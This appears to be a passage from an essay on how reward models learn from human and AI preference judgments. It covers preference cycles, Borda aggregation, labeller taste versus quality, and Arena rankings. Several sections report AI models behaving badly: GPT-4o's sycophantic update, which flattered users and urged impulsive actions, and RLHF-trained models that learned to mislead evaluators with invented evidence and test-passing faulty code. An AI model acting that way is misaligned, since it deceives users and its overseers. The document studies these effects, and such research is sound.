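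Recent studies have measured cycles in the judgments of language models. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested three models as judges of long answers to complex questions. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) used two public preference datasets. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares models in pairs.

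| Judge | Cycles among three responses | Study |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Llama 4 | 12.2% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 | 15.3% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.8% | *Pairwise or Pointwise?* |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% | Xu and colleagues |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices were close to random. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles most often when the three competing models were about equally good, as one would expect if many cycles come from close calls. Position bias also contributes to cycles. A judge that always picks the first response will choose A over B, B over C and C over A if the responses in each pair appear in that order.

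*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that more capable models were less likely to have cyclic preferences, with a correlation of −0.67 across 20 models on one set of choices (−0.60 without the models that had a strong position bias). This pattern suggests that many of the cycles are mistakes. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers another explanation, in which a model switches between several consistent orderings and the cycle appears only when someone pools its answers.

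All these rates are for AI judges, and human labellers may behave differently. Even when each person's preferences are consistent, a majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so cycles in pooled human data would not necessarily mean that any labeller was inconsistent.

### Models that allow cycles

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the single score with a list of numbers. In the simplest version of their general preference model, each response has two, x and y, and

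log-odds that A beats B = x(A)y(B) − y(A)x(B)

Swapping A and B reverses the sign, as it should. If y is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to x(A) − x(B), which is the Bradley–Terry model. But if x and y place three responses evenly around a circle of radius 1, each beats the next about 70% of the time, so the preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

A network that reads two responses together can also represent cycles, but comparing every pair among 500 responses would take 124,750 readings. The general preference model reads each response once, so it would need only 500.

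Zhang and colleagues tested it on artificial cycles that they built from an existing dataset, using qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. It predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley–Terry models scored between 50% and 63%. The researchers describe those scores as random guessing, but a ranking can match at most two of the three results in a cycle, so Bradley–Terry could not have scored above 67%.

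The gains on ordinary data were smaller. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the average score rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. In one series of runs that used the larger reward models to train a language model, the general preference model raised the final win rate from 38.6% to 41.5%. The average response also grew from 1,969 to 3,249 tokens, and after an adjustment for length the win rate was lower than with Bradley–Terry.

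Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, found a weakness in the general preference model. With two numbers per response, it cannot represent a cycle together with a fourth response that beats all three. On the circle, a response beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it, and the members of a cycle are spread too far round. Longer lists help, but for any fixed length some cycles leave no room for an overall winner. Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary score:

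log-odds that A beats B = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic part

An outstanding response can then have a high r however the others compare with each other. This improved the 2-billion-parameter model's results on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, by 1.23%. Gains this small suggest that cycles are a minor part of what current benchmarks measure, or that a single score already captures most of it.

### Nash learning

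In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Munos, Valko and colleagues drop the score. They train a network to predict which of two responses people will prefer, then look for a language model whose responses no other model can beat more than half the time. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time.

They give an example with three responses and three types of person, who make up 31.3%, 34.3% and 34.3% of the population. Each type has a firm preference about one pair of responses and is indifferent about the other two pairs. Overall, the second response beats the first, the first beats the third, and the third beats the second. The first response has a slightly higher Bradley–Terry score than the others, so a language model trained only to maximise the score will always give it. A rival that always gave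 the second response would beat that model 66% of the time. The Nash solution gives the first two responses 34.3% of the time each and the third 31.3%.

Munos and colleagues consider this mixture better aligned with the diversity of people's preferences, and it does change more smoothly when the population changes slightly. But players mix moves in rock-paper-scissors because a predictable player loses, and someone asking an assistant a question is not trying to exploit its habits. The random mixture also does not depend on which type of person is asking.

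Predicting each pair directly also makes a model less sensitive to which responses labellers happened to compare, an advantage that doesn't depend on mixing. When Bradley–Terry fits imperfectly, its scores depend on that selection. In Bertrand's three-player chess example, B was rated 77 points above A because B beat C so heavily, but without C, A would have been rated 35 points above B. As a language model improves, it produces a different pool of responses, so old scores may no longer apply. A model that predicts each pair directly can still be wrong about responses unlike any in its training data.

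### A perfect fit with two different winners

Maximising the score and maximising the win rate can conflict even when Bradley–Terry fits perfectly. Munos and colleagues show this with three responses whose scores are 0, log 9 and log 2. These are the chances that the response in each row beats the one in each column:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1/10 | 1/3 |
| Second | 9/10 | 1/2 | 9/11 |
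| Third | 2/3 | 2/11 | 1/2 |

The second response is best by either standard, so an unrestricted language model should always give it. But suppose the model must give the first response twice as often as the second. It can still avoid both by always giving the third. Giving the first response two-thirds of the time and the second one-third has an average score of (log 9) / 3, or 0.73. Always giving the third has an average score of log 2, or 0.69. Yet in a direct contest, the third response wins

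2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 2/11 = 50/99

or 50.5% of the time. The option with the lower average score therefore wins more often.

That margin is tiny, but other scores give a larger one. With scores of 0, log 99 and log 4, the mixture averages 1.53 and the third response scores 1.39, yet the third response beats the mixture 55% of the time. Average score and win rate can disagree because scores have no upper limit and win rates do. When a response's win rate rises from 90% to 99%, its lead in score grows by 2.4, but it wins only nine more comparisons in a hundred.

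Ordinary training imposes a softer version of this restriction through the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the restriction is less contrived than it may look. A chess player has no similar choice to make, because a rating records past results and nobody uses it to decide how often a weaker player should play.

### Language models as players

The tournament analogy works much better when the player is a whole language model. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a model plays thousands of matches against many opponents. Its performance also varies, somewhat like a human player's, because it writes some answers better than others.

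Arena first used Elo's rule to update its ratings after every vote. In late 2023 it switched to fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once, which suits players that don't normally improve between games. It has since added adjustments for style. It reports the results on Elo's scale, so a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, counting ties as half.

Averaging over many prompts seems to remove most cycles. Xu and colleagues found cycles on individual instructions but none in the overall results for 20 models when GPT-4-Turbo judged every pair in both orders. Their ranking was also closer to Arena's when they compared every model with every other and fitted Bradley–Terry than when they compared each model with one fixed opponent, with a rank correlation of 96.4% rather than 95.0%.

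Models can still beat one another in a cycle even if everyone agrees on the quality of every answer. In another example from Munos and colleagues, one model gives answers with qualities of 2, 4 and 9, a second gives 1, 6 and 8, and a third gives 3, 5 and 7. Each model gives its three answers equally often. The first model then beats the second in five matches out of nine, and the second beats the third and the third beats the first at the same rate. No rating of the three models could predict these results, even though a reward model could score the answers perfectly.

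A rating also depends on how the organisers run the tournament. Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Arena let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each have a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high by luck. New votes after release will gradually correct this, unless the rating is already final.

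The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about 20% of the data from Arena's votes, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. Developers could use these data to train models for the kinds of prompt that Arena's visitors send. Arena had also quietly retired many models, which can leave parts of the tournament poorly connected, the problem Zermelo identified in 1928.

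Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis and replied that a developer isn't treated unfairly when another chooses to submit more models for testing. That is a reasonable defence of testing as a way to find the version people like best, but it doesn't address the statistical problem with publishing only the highest of many noisy ratings. Chess federations avoid this problem by counting every rated game a player finishes.

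### Tasks as opponents

For some prompts, a computer can check the answer by running a program against a set of tests or verifying every step of a formal proof, so no labeller decides the result. But the contest is between a language model and a task, not between two responses.

The same equation covers this case. In 1960, the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published a model of exam results in which

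P(person solves task) = σ(ability − difficulty)

The Bradley–Terry model can treat a task as the opponent. Chess websites rate puzzles this way. When a player solves a puzzle, the player's rating rises and the puzzle's falls. Developers can also rate language models and tasks on a common scale, then test the ratings on tasks the models have not yet tried.

Such a rating measures something close to what a chess rating measures, and it has some of the same limits. It describes ability on a particular set of tasks, and a model that is strong in algebra may be weak in geometry. The checks can also be incomplete, so a program may pass every test and still fail on an input the tests don't cover.

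An individual response is still closer to a move in a puzzle than to a player, because it either solves the problem or doesn't. Two correct proofs both pass, even if one is clear and the other almost unreadable, so a developer who wants the clearer one has to ask a judge to choose.

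## Can labellers be treated like consumers choosing for themselves?

An expert may prefer the shorter of two correct proofs, while a student may prefer the one that spells out every step. Neither has made a mistake, and an economist would say that they have different tastes. Differences in taste explain some disagreements between labellers better than errors of judgment do. But labellers choose on behalf of other people, so most of the reasons economists give for deferring to shoppers don't apply to them.

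### People who want different answers

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts, often about their values or a controversial topic. They rated up to four responses at a time on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave them no guidelines on what made a response good. This produced 68,371 ratings from 8,011 conversations.

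In a survey beforehand, most participants agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether it should align with their values, with an average of 54 and widely spread answers. Model rankings also differed by region. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia. Some of this may be chance, since random samples of 100 participants also gave quite different rankings. In the American sample, no model was the favourite more than 45% of the time when it appeared with three others. That could reflect differences in taste, but people who shared one standard and applied it inconsistently might produce a similar figure.

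Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, looked for particular differences in values by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. For most prompts, one response leaned towards traditional values and another towards secular ones, or one stressed security and another self-expression. The third response was balanced, and the fourth was a language model's default answer. In every country, people's average choices centred on the balanced response, but a substantial share of people leaned in each direction.

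The survey probably overstates how much people differ, because each person's score on a dimension, from 0 to 1, is an average over only about seven prompts. Someone who picked at random among the three written responses would score below 0.3 or above 0.7 about a quarter of the time. The researchers also built a dataset, Community Alignment, that is better suited to separating taste from noise. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators, with a median of 67 each. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the responses.

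Tastes also have to last to explain much. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants after two years and showed them what they had written about how an AI model should behave. Of these, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people tend to accept statements they are told are their own, as the choice-blindness experiments showed. Many of the statements also asked for things nearly everyone wants, such as accuracy.

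The returning participants then talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was a standard Llama model, and another was given a written description of the participant. The researchers trained a third on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings and a fourth to adapt to each person's own ratings. Participants preferred the personalised model's first response 31.8% of the time and the pooled model's 28.5%, against 22.0% for the standard model and 17.7% for the one with the description. After full conversations, the personalised model's average rating was only 1.46 points out of 100 higher than the pooled model's. People may differ less than the surveys suggest, or the method may have had too little data to learn from, since the median PRISM participant held only six conversations.

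### One score for two groups

Even if tastes differ, standard training gives each response a single score. Suppose that 60% of labellers prefer response A to response B and choose it 90% of the time, while the other 40% prefer B and choose it 90% of the time. The pooled share for A is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

Those are odds of 1.38, so the fitted gap is 0.32. But each labeller's own gap is log 9, or about 2.2, in favour of A for the first group and B for the second.

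The fitted gap would be the same if every labeller slightly preferred A and chose it 58% of the time. In that case, a language model that always gave A would suit everyone fairly well. With the two groups, the same model would give 40% of people a response they would reject nine times out of ten.

A single comparison from each person can't distinguish these populations. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, make the same point about a group whose members are all indifferent and a group split evenly between strong opposing views. Asking each labeller twice would help, as it would with the train commuters. Economists can represent such groups with a mixed logit, but a standard reward model has no input for the labeller's identity.

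The fitted gap also differs from the average of the labellers' gaps, which is 0.44 in this example. The difference can be much larger when one group cares more than the other. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Suppose the information lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 10 for the other 20%. Including it raises average utility by 1.2. But if each user labels by their own preference, four labels in five go against including it, and the reward model scores an answer with the information 1.39 lower than one without it.

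Siththaranjan and his co-authors prove that no method can always recover even the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. The comparisons don't record how much the low-income students benefit, so better training can't recover it. They also prove that the fitted scores do rank responses by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably ordinary distribution for every response. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet that condition, because the information matters far more to some students than to others.

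### Borda's voting rule

The pooled scores rank responses by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival below them. For a response, the equivalent is the share of labellers who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses.

To see why, suppose that there are enough comparisons of every pair and that each response can have any score. At the best fit, a small change to one score can't improve the loss. For response A, this means that

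average of σ(s(A) − s(other)) = average share of labellers who prefer A

where both averages run over all the responses and count A as tied with itself. The left side rises as s(A) rises, so a response with a larger average share must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to Zermelo, whose balanced tournaments ranked players by total score for the same reason. Siththaranjan and colleagues apply the result to labellers with different preferences, where no single set of Bradley–Terry scores may fit the choices.

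Suppose that 60% of labellers rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and 100% with C. That averages 70%, so B gets the highest score. The fitted scores predict that 58% of labellers will prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

B is a compromise that nobody ranks last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda's rule favours broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, and mention the old criticism that the rule rewards blandness. A compromise seems a reasonable default for an assistant that must give everyone the same answer, but it is a poor choice if the assistant can find out what each person wants.

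Many developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice, as if the minority labels were noise. This can unintentionally change the winner. In this example, A would win both its comparisons and get the highest score.

Real reward models can also break the rule, because they can't score each response independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, training can rank one response below another even though every labeller prefers the first. The weights that best fit all the other comparisons may put that pair in the wrong order.

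### Near-duplicate responses

Under Borda's rule, the winner can depend on how many versions of a losing response are in the data. If 70% of labellers rank three responses A, B, C and 30% rank them B, C, A, then A wins 70% of its comparisons on average and B wins 65%, so A comes first. If the data also include a paraphrase of C that labellers like as much as C, A still wins 70%. But B now has two rivals that it always beats, so its average rises to 77% and it takes first place, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

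The paraphrase changes the scores here because two groups are treated as one. If one set of Bradley–Terry scores fitted everyone's choices exactly, the paraphrase would have made no difference. The red-bus problem also involves near-copies, but those distort predictions of what people choose from a larger set, rather than the scores that a model learns from pairs.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard training is sensitive to near-duplicates. They also demonstrate this sensitivity with descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who gave different weights to food, art and romance. In the original data, descriptions of romance received the highest average reward. After the researchers added near-duplicates, descriptions of art received the highest.

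Their remedy weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Near-duplicates share their part of the space, so adding one hardly changes the total weight of that kind of answer. With these weights, the average rewards for the Paris descriptions stayed roughly the same. But someone still has to decide how to measure closeness, and a small change of wording can reverse an answer's meaning. Procaccia and his co-authors draw no conclusion about how often duplicates cause problems in practice.

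Language models tend to give similar responses to the same prompt, though, and this can also prevent people from expressing their tastes. When Zhang and colleagues drew four responses to each prompt from the same model, on average only 15% of the sets included one that leaned towards traditional values, so someone who wanted such a response usually couldn't choose one. Asking a model to write four responses that represented diverse values raised the figure to 60%. Zhang and colleagues also found that standard training methods could barely learn these differences in values from PRISM's original responses, which may help explain why personalised training added so little in PRISM-X.

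### Choosing for someone else

Labels may differ because labellers were given different instructions, rather than because their tastes differ. Anthropic's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, for instance, were collected under separate instructions, so disagreement in the combined data can't all be read as taste. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on these data and tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, and the one trained on both kinds of comparison did so 25.1% of the time.

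Even with a single set of instructions, a labeller is more like a supermarket's wine buyer than a shopper. The buyer may love dry sherry but order very little of it, because the job is to choose what customers want. If customers don't buy the wine, the buyer has made a mistake, even if the choice was sincere. An economist would normally accept a shopper's choice of wine as a fact about that shopper's tastes, but the buyer's order is partly a forecast of other people's tastes.

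People's own tastes can be a poor guide to what others want. Using the PRISM ratings, Kirk and colleagues had random groups of participants choose the model they rated highest on average, then checked how well it suited everyone else. Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that suited the population badly. When a group came from only one part of the population, such as men, people outside that part tended to be worse off. The participants had rated responses by their own preferences, so the experiment doesn't show how well labellers can predict other people's preferences when they try.

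A labeller's choice also resembles a vote, because it influences what many people will receive. Shoppers have no reason to buy tea when they want coffee, but voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues note this known weakness of Borda's rule. In the example with the 60–40 split, the larger group could make A win by pretending to prefer C to B. B's average share would fall from 70% to 40%, while A's would stay at 60%. Most paid labellers probably don't care enough to do this, but an organised group of users might.

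### Choices that cost nothing

Shoppers pay for what they choose, so they have a reason to think carefully. Economists use the term "hypothetical bias" for the difference between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. James Murphy and colleagues reviewed 28 studies in 2005 and found that the median ratio of hypothetical to real value was 1.35, though some studies reported much larger gaps.

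This doesn't necessarily mean that labellers choose the wrong response. In a beef steak experiment that Jayson Lusk and Ted Schroeder published in 2004, people who didn't have to pay were more likely to say they would buy a steak. But the extra amount they would pay for a better steak was generally about the same as when the money was real. A labeller's task is more like comparing two steaks than deciding whether to buy one, and the labeller can't turn down both responses.

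Of a response's drawbacks, labellers are most likely to ignore the time it takes to read. In PRISM-X, each additional 100 characters in a first response multiplied the odds that a participant would choose it by about 1.57. Longer responses may have been more informative, but labellers are paid to read, so they have less reason to mind the extra length than a person with a deadline.

Kirk and colleagues also asked the PRISM-X participants how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model. On average, participants offered 43 cents more for the personalised model than for the standard one. In the procedure the researchers used, a buyer normally states a maximum price, then buys at a randomly drawn price if it is no higher than that maximum. Honesty is then the best strategy, because overstating the maximum risks overpaying. In this study, however, nobody had to buy anything, so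 participants lost nothing by exaggerating.

In 72% of cases, participants would pay most for the model they rated highest. Their stated favourite matched their behaviour, such as which model they spoke to first and how much they wrote to it, only about 30% to 39% of the time. Chance alone would produce a match about 25% of the time with four models. But the behaviour may be a poor measure of preference, since people sometimes write more to a model because it has misunderstood them.

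### Answers that buyers can't judge

A shopper can judge a necktie by inspecting it before buying it, and a coffee by drinking it. In 1973, the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni described credence goods, whose quality buyers can't easily judge even after using them. For example, after a garage replaces a part, the owner can tell that the car runs but may never know whether it needed the part.

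Much of the advice people get from language models is a credence good, meaning that they can't fully judge its quality even after using it. Someone who follows a model's advice on a tax return and hears nothing from the tax office still doesn't know whether they could have paid less. A recipe is easier to judge, because the user can cook it and taste the result. But a labeller comparing two recipes normally cooks neither, so they have to guess how the dishes would taste.

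Economists' main argument for deferring to choosers is that they know things the analyst doesn't. That argument is weaker for labellers, who know how a response strikes them but may know less than the developer about whether it is true. A labeller who wants accurate tax advice can pick an answer with an error in it, like the commuter who was wrong about the train.

A customer's satisfaction is weak evidence that a repair was honest, so buyers of repairs and other credence goods often rely on second opinions, warranties and professional licences. The closest equivalents for a developer are expert labellers and fact-checking.

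### Thumbs-up as a purchase

Developers can avoid some of these problems by learning from users instead of paid labellers. Users ask their own questions and use the answers, so their votes and thumbs-up clicks look much more like consumer choices. OpenAI gave these signals more influence in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT.

The update made the model sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines AI sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, for instance through overly flattering or agreeable answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

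Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. The episode doesn't prove that the clicks were responsible, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations.

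The tests before release are stronger evidence against treating approval as decisive. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company released it because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when users' reactions looked good.

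A defender of consumer choice could object that OpenAI had put its own judgment above its customers', since some users may really have wanted a flattering assistant. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, partly accepts that tastes differ. It says a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users, and promises a choice of personalities. But it also says the update relied too much on short-term feedback, and that OpenAI would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

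That criticism applies to thumbs-up clicks even if the user is the right person to ask. Users often click before they have acted on the advice. Someone whom ChatGPT encourages to quit a job may be delighted that evening but regret it six months later. A click also costs nothing, and the user is usually rating one answer without an alternative to compare it with. Continuing to pay for a subscription is closer to a real purchase, but it covers hundreds of answers and is weak evidence about any one of them.

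PRISM-X provides later evidence that people reward sycophancy. An AI grader scored the models' responses for several traits on scales from 1 to 10. The models trained on PRISM ratings scored 0.50 higher for sycophancy than the others, and 0.63 higher for seeking a personal relationship with the user. With response length and the other traits held constant, participants' ratings were 2.25 points higher out of 100 for each extra point of sycophancy. Participants rewarded specific, concrete answers about twice as strongly. The study measured only their approval, and didn't follow them to see whether the more sycophantic models harmed them.

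Myra Cheng and colleagues came closer to measuring harm in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They ran two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. Some of them may have been in the right, but their ratings could not distinguish them from those the model had misled.

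## What evidence would show whether a reward score tracks quality or taste?

To find out whether a score tracks quality, a developer needs evidence besides the choices that produced the score, because those choices could reflect quality or taste equally well. For example, more ratings from the people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model would not have shown which of them had been in the right.

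### Why a good fit can't decide

If 75 of 100 labellers choose response A over response B, the fitted gap is 1.10 whether the other 25 made a mistake or simply like B more. On either reading, the probability of getting that particular list of 100 answers is

0.75⁷⁵ × 0.25²⁵

Testing the model on new labels can't show whether its score tracks quality or taste, because in either case we would expect about 75% of the next 100 labellers to choose A. Successful forecasts are better evidence that chess ratings measure strength, because the rules of chess determine who wins the next game, whereas a new label only records another person's judgement. Thurstone's consistency checks and McFadden's BART forecast leave the question open for similar reasons.

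Asking each labeller to judge the same pair twice doesn't show whether the score tracks quality or taste either, because a labeller can repeat a mistake. A labeller who always mistakes a confident tone for quality is as consistent as one who prefers that tone.

The usual measure of a reward model, its accuracy on pairs held back from training, may barely fall when some of the training labels are wrong. *Aligning to Illusions* reports that randomly reversing 10% of the labels in Anthropic's data before training lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing half of them left no information in the labels, and the correlation between a response's score and its length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. The experiment then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses. As the number of candidates grew, the model trained on half-reversed labels gave its picks higher scores, but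 a model trained on the original labels scored those picks no higher than random ones.

### What each reading predicts

The two readings differ once something changes besides the number of labels.

| What changes | If the score tracks quality | If the score tracks taste |
|---|---|---|
| Judges get more time, expertise or tools | Verdicts converge | Judges may become more consistent, but stay divided |
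| An independent outcome becomes available | Higher scores go with better outcomes | The two need not be related |
| Different people judge | Competent groups give similar scores | Scores differ between groups, and the differences last |
| Style changes but content doesn't | Scores change little, unless style affects usefulness | Scores change as much as people care about style |

Passing one test only modestly supports the view that a reward score tracks quality, because a score that tracks taste could also pass if labellers happen to share a taste or to like accurate answers. Passing several tests would be hard to explain as taste. Failing a test is also ambiguous, because labellers can judge quality and get it wrong. If they approve a program that crashes, they have made a factual mistake, so the score is a poor measure of quality even though quality is what they were judging.

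Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that some labellers have no stable preference. If so, those labellers' verdicts should change when a researcher repeats the question later, rewords it or swaps the order of the responses. These checks would miss differences in how labellers interpret the question, because a labeller who takes "helpful" to mean informative and one who takes it to mean emotionally supportive can both answer consistently.

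### More time, expertise and tools

Physics provides a clear case of experts changing their verdicts. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems collected from specialists, whose own solutions served as the answer key. A typical problem would take a leading expert up to a day. In *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, Tabarrok (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Suvrat Raju, as saying that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first scored in the "late eighties" out of 100. But the models defended their answers, and when the specialists checked their own calculations, they found subtle errors in several. After they corrected these, Astra had 49 of the 50 right, which implies that about five of its correct answers had first been marked wrong.

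The judges here were experts who had a written solution, and their verdict was still wrong. A second look moved them towards the right answer, as the quality reading predicts. This convergence is stronger evidence than the agreement OpenAI's researchers reached by discussing summaries, because the physicists found errors that others could check. However, the re-examination began with answers the models had apparently got wrong, so it could easily have missed a mistake that a specialist and Astra both made.

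Corrected calculations settled the disputes, so Tabarrok goes too far in concluding that the AI's answers had become the ground truth for testing the experts. In November 2026, a widely shared post listed 872 "major errors" in astrophysics papers, compiled with Claude Opus 5.5. Many of the errors were the AI's own, according to *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett 2026). The first item was an objection to a claim that some simulations matched observations. The astrophysicist Paul Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous, but supported by evidence and not an error.

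In a larger audit, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. On the three benchmarks with questions from public sources, they attributed 148 of 152 cases to the grader or the question and four to the model. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong, so they could find correct answers that the grader had rejected but not wrong answers that it had accepted.

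Judges of long factual answers may give too much weight to the writing and too little to the facts. To address this, *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave AI judges web search and the ability to run code. The tools improved the judges' performance on factual, mathematical and coding tasks in many cases, but not all.

### Approval without correctness

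When a question has a known answer, researchers can compare people's approval of a response with whether it is correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made this comparison before and after training two small language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and they could run the programs on their own tests.

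The researchers tried two reward models for the questions, a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and a specific one trained on people's judgments of similar answers. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, roughly how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' errors before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
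| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a fall of 1.8 points with the general reward. The trained models became better at defending wrong answers, sometimes with invented evidence, and at writing faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training with the general reward, evaluators accepted 46.7% of the earlier answers and 70.2% of the later ones.

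Taste is a poor explanation for this, because Wen and colleagues paid evaluators more for correct verdicts. On the programming task, an evaluator's verdicts correlated at 0.49 with correctness and at 0.63 with another evaluator's verdicts. If the evaluators' mistakes had been independent, the second correlation would have been only about 0.24, the square of 0.49. The evaluators evidently shared a source of error that adding more evaluators would not have removed.

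Wen and colleagues did not test evaluators with longer time limits, so the limits may have made the problem worse. But the specific reward model had learned from people who judged without a time limit, and training against it still made wrong answers more convincing. The answer key for the passages also came from three to five people working without a time limit. The programs had a more independent check, with an average of 34 tests per problem.

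*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of an assistant's responses received a perfect satisfaction rating, a 48% increase over the original model. On a benchmark about products for sale, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

### A different set of judges

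Scores for fiction can depend greatly on who judges it. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers compared passages by human writers with passages by AI models. When the models worked from prompts alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing for quality (odds ratio 0.13, where 1 means no preference), while the general readers preferred the AI writing (odds ratio 1.82).

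The trained readers also agreed with one another much more. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.41 for writing quality and the general readers scored 0.08. A reward model trained on the general readers' choices would have favoured passages that the trained readers usually rejected. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) describes a similar split in earlier studies. Ordinary readers sometimes preferred AI writing even to Shakespeare's, while literary experts in two other studies judged AI writing worse than professional writers' work.

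Demographic groups also rank models differently. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), a language model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Older people may want different things from a model, which would be evidence that the score tracks taste. But the differences could also come from what people of different ages know or ask about, and some of them are bound to be chance.

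Expertise is a more likely explanation than taste for how differently two groups of voters treated citations. *Search Arena* (2025) found that on the public site of the same name, which compares models that search the web, citations supporting a claim raised a response's score about as much as irrelevant ones, with coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27. *SciArena* (2025) found that researchers voting on answers about scientific literature clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. The comparison is imperfect because the two sites attract different questions. Still, few people would say they wanted a citation they knew was irrelevant, so the public voters had probably missed a fault that the researchers noticed.

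### Length, formatting and tone

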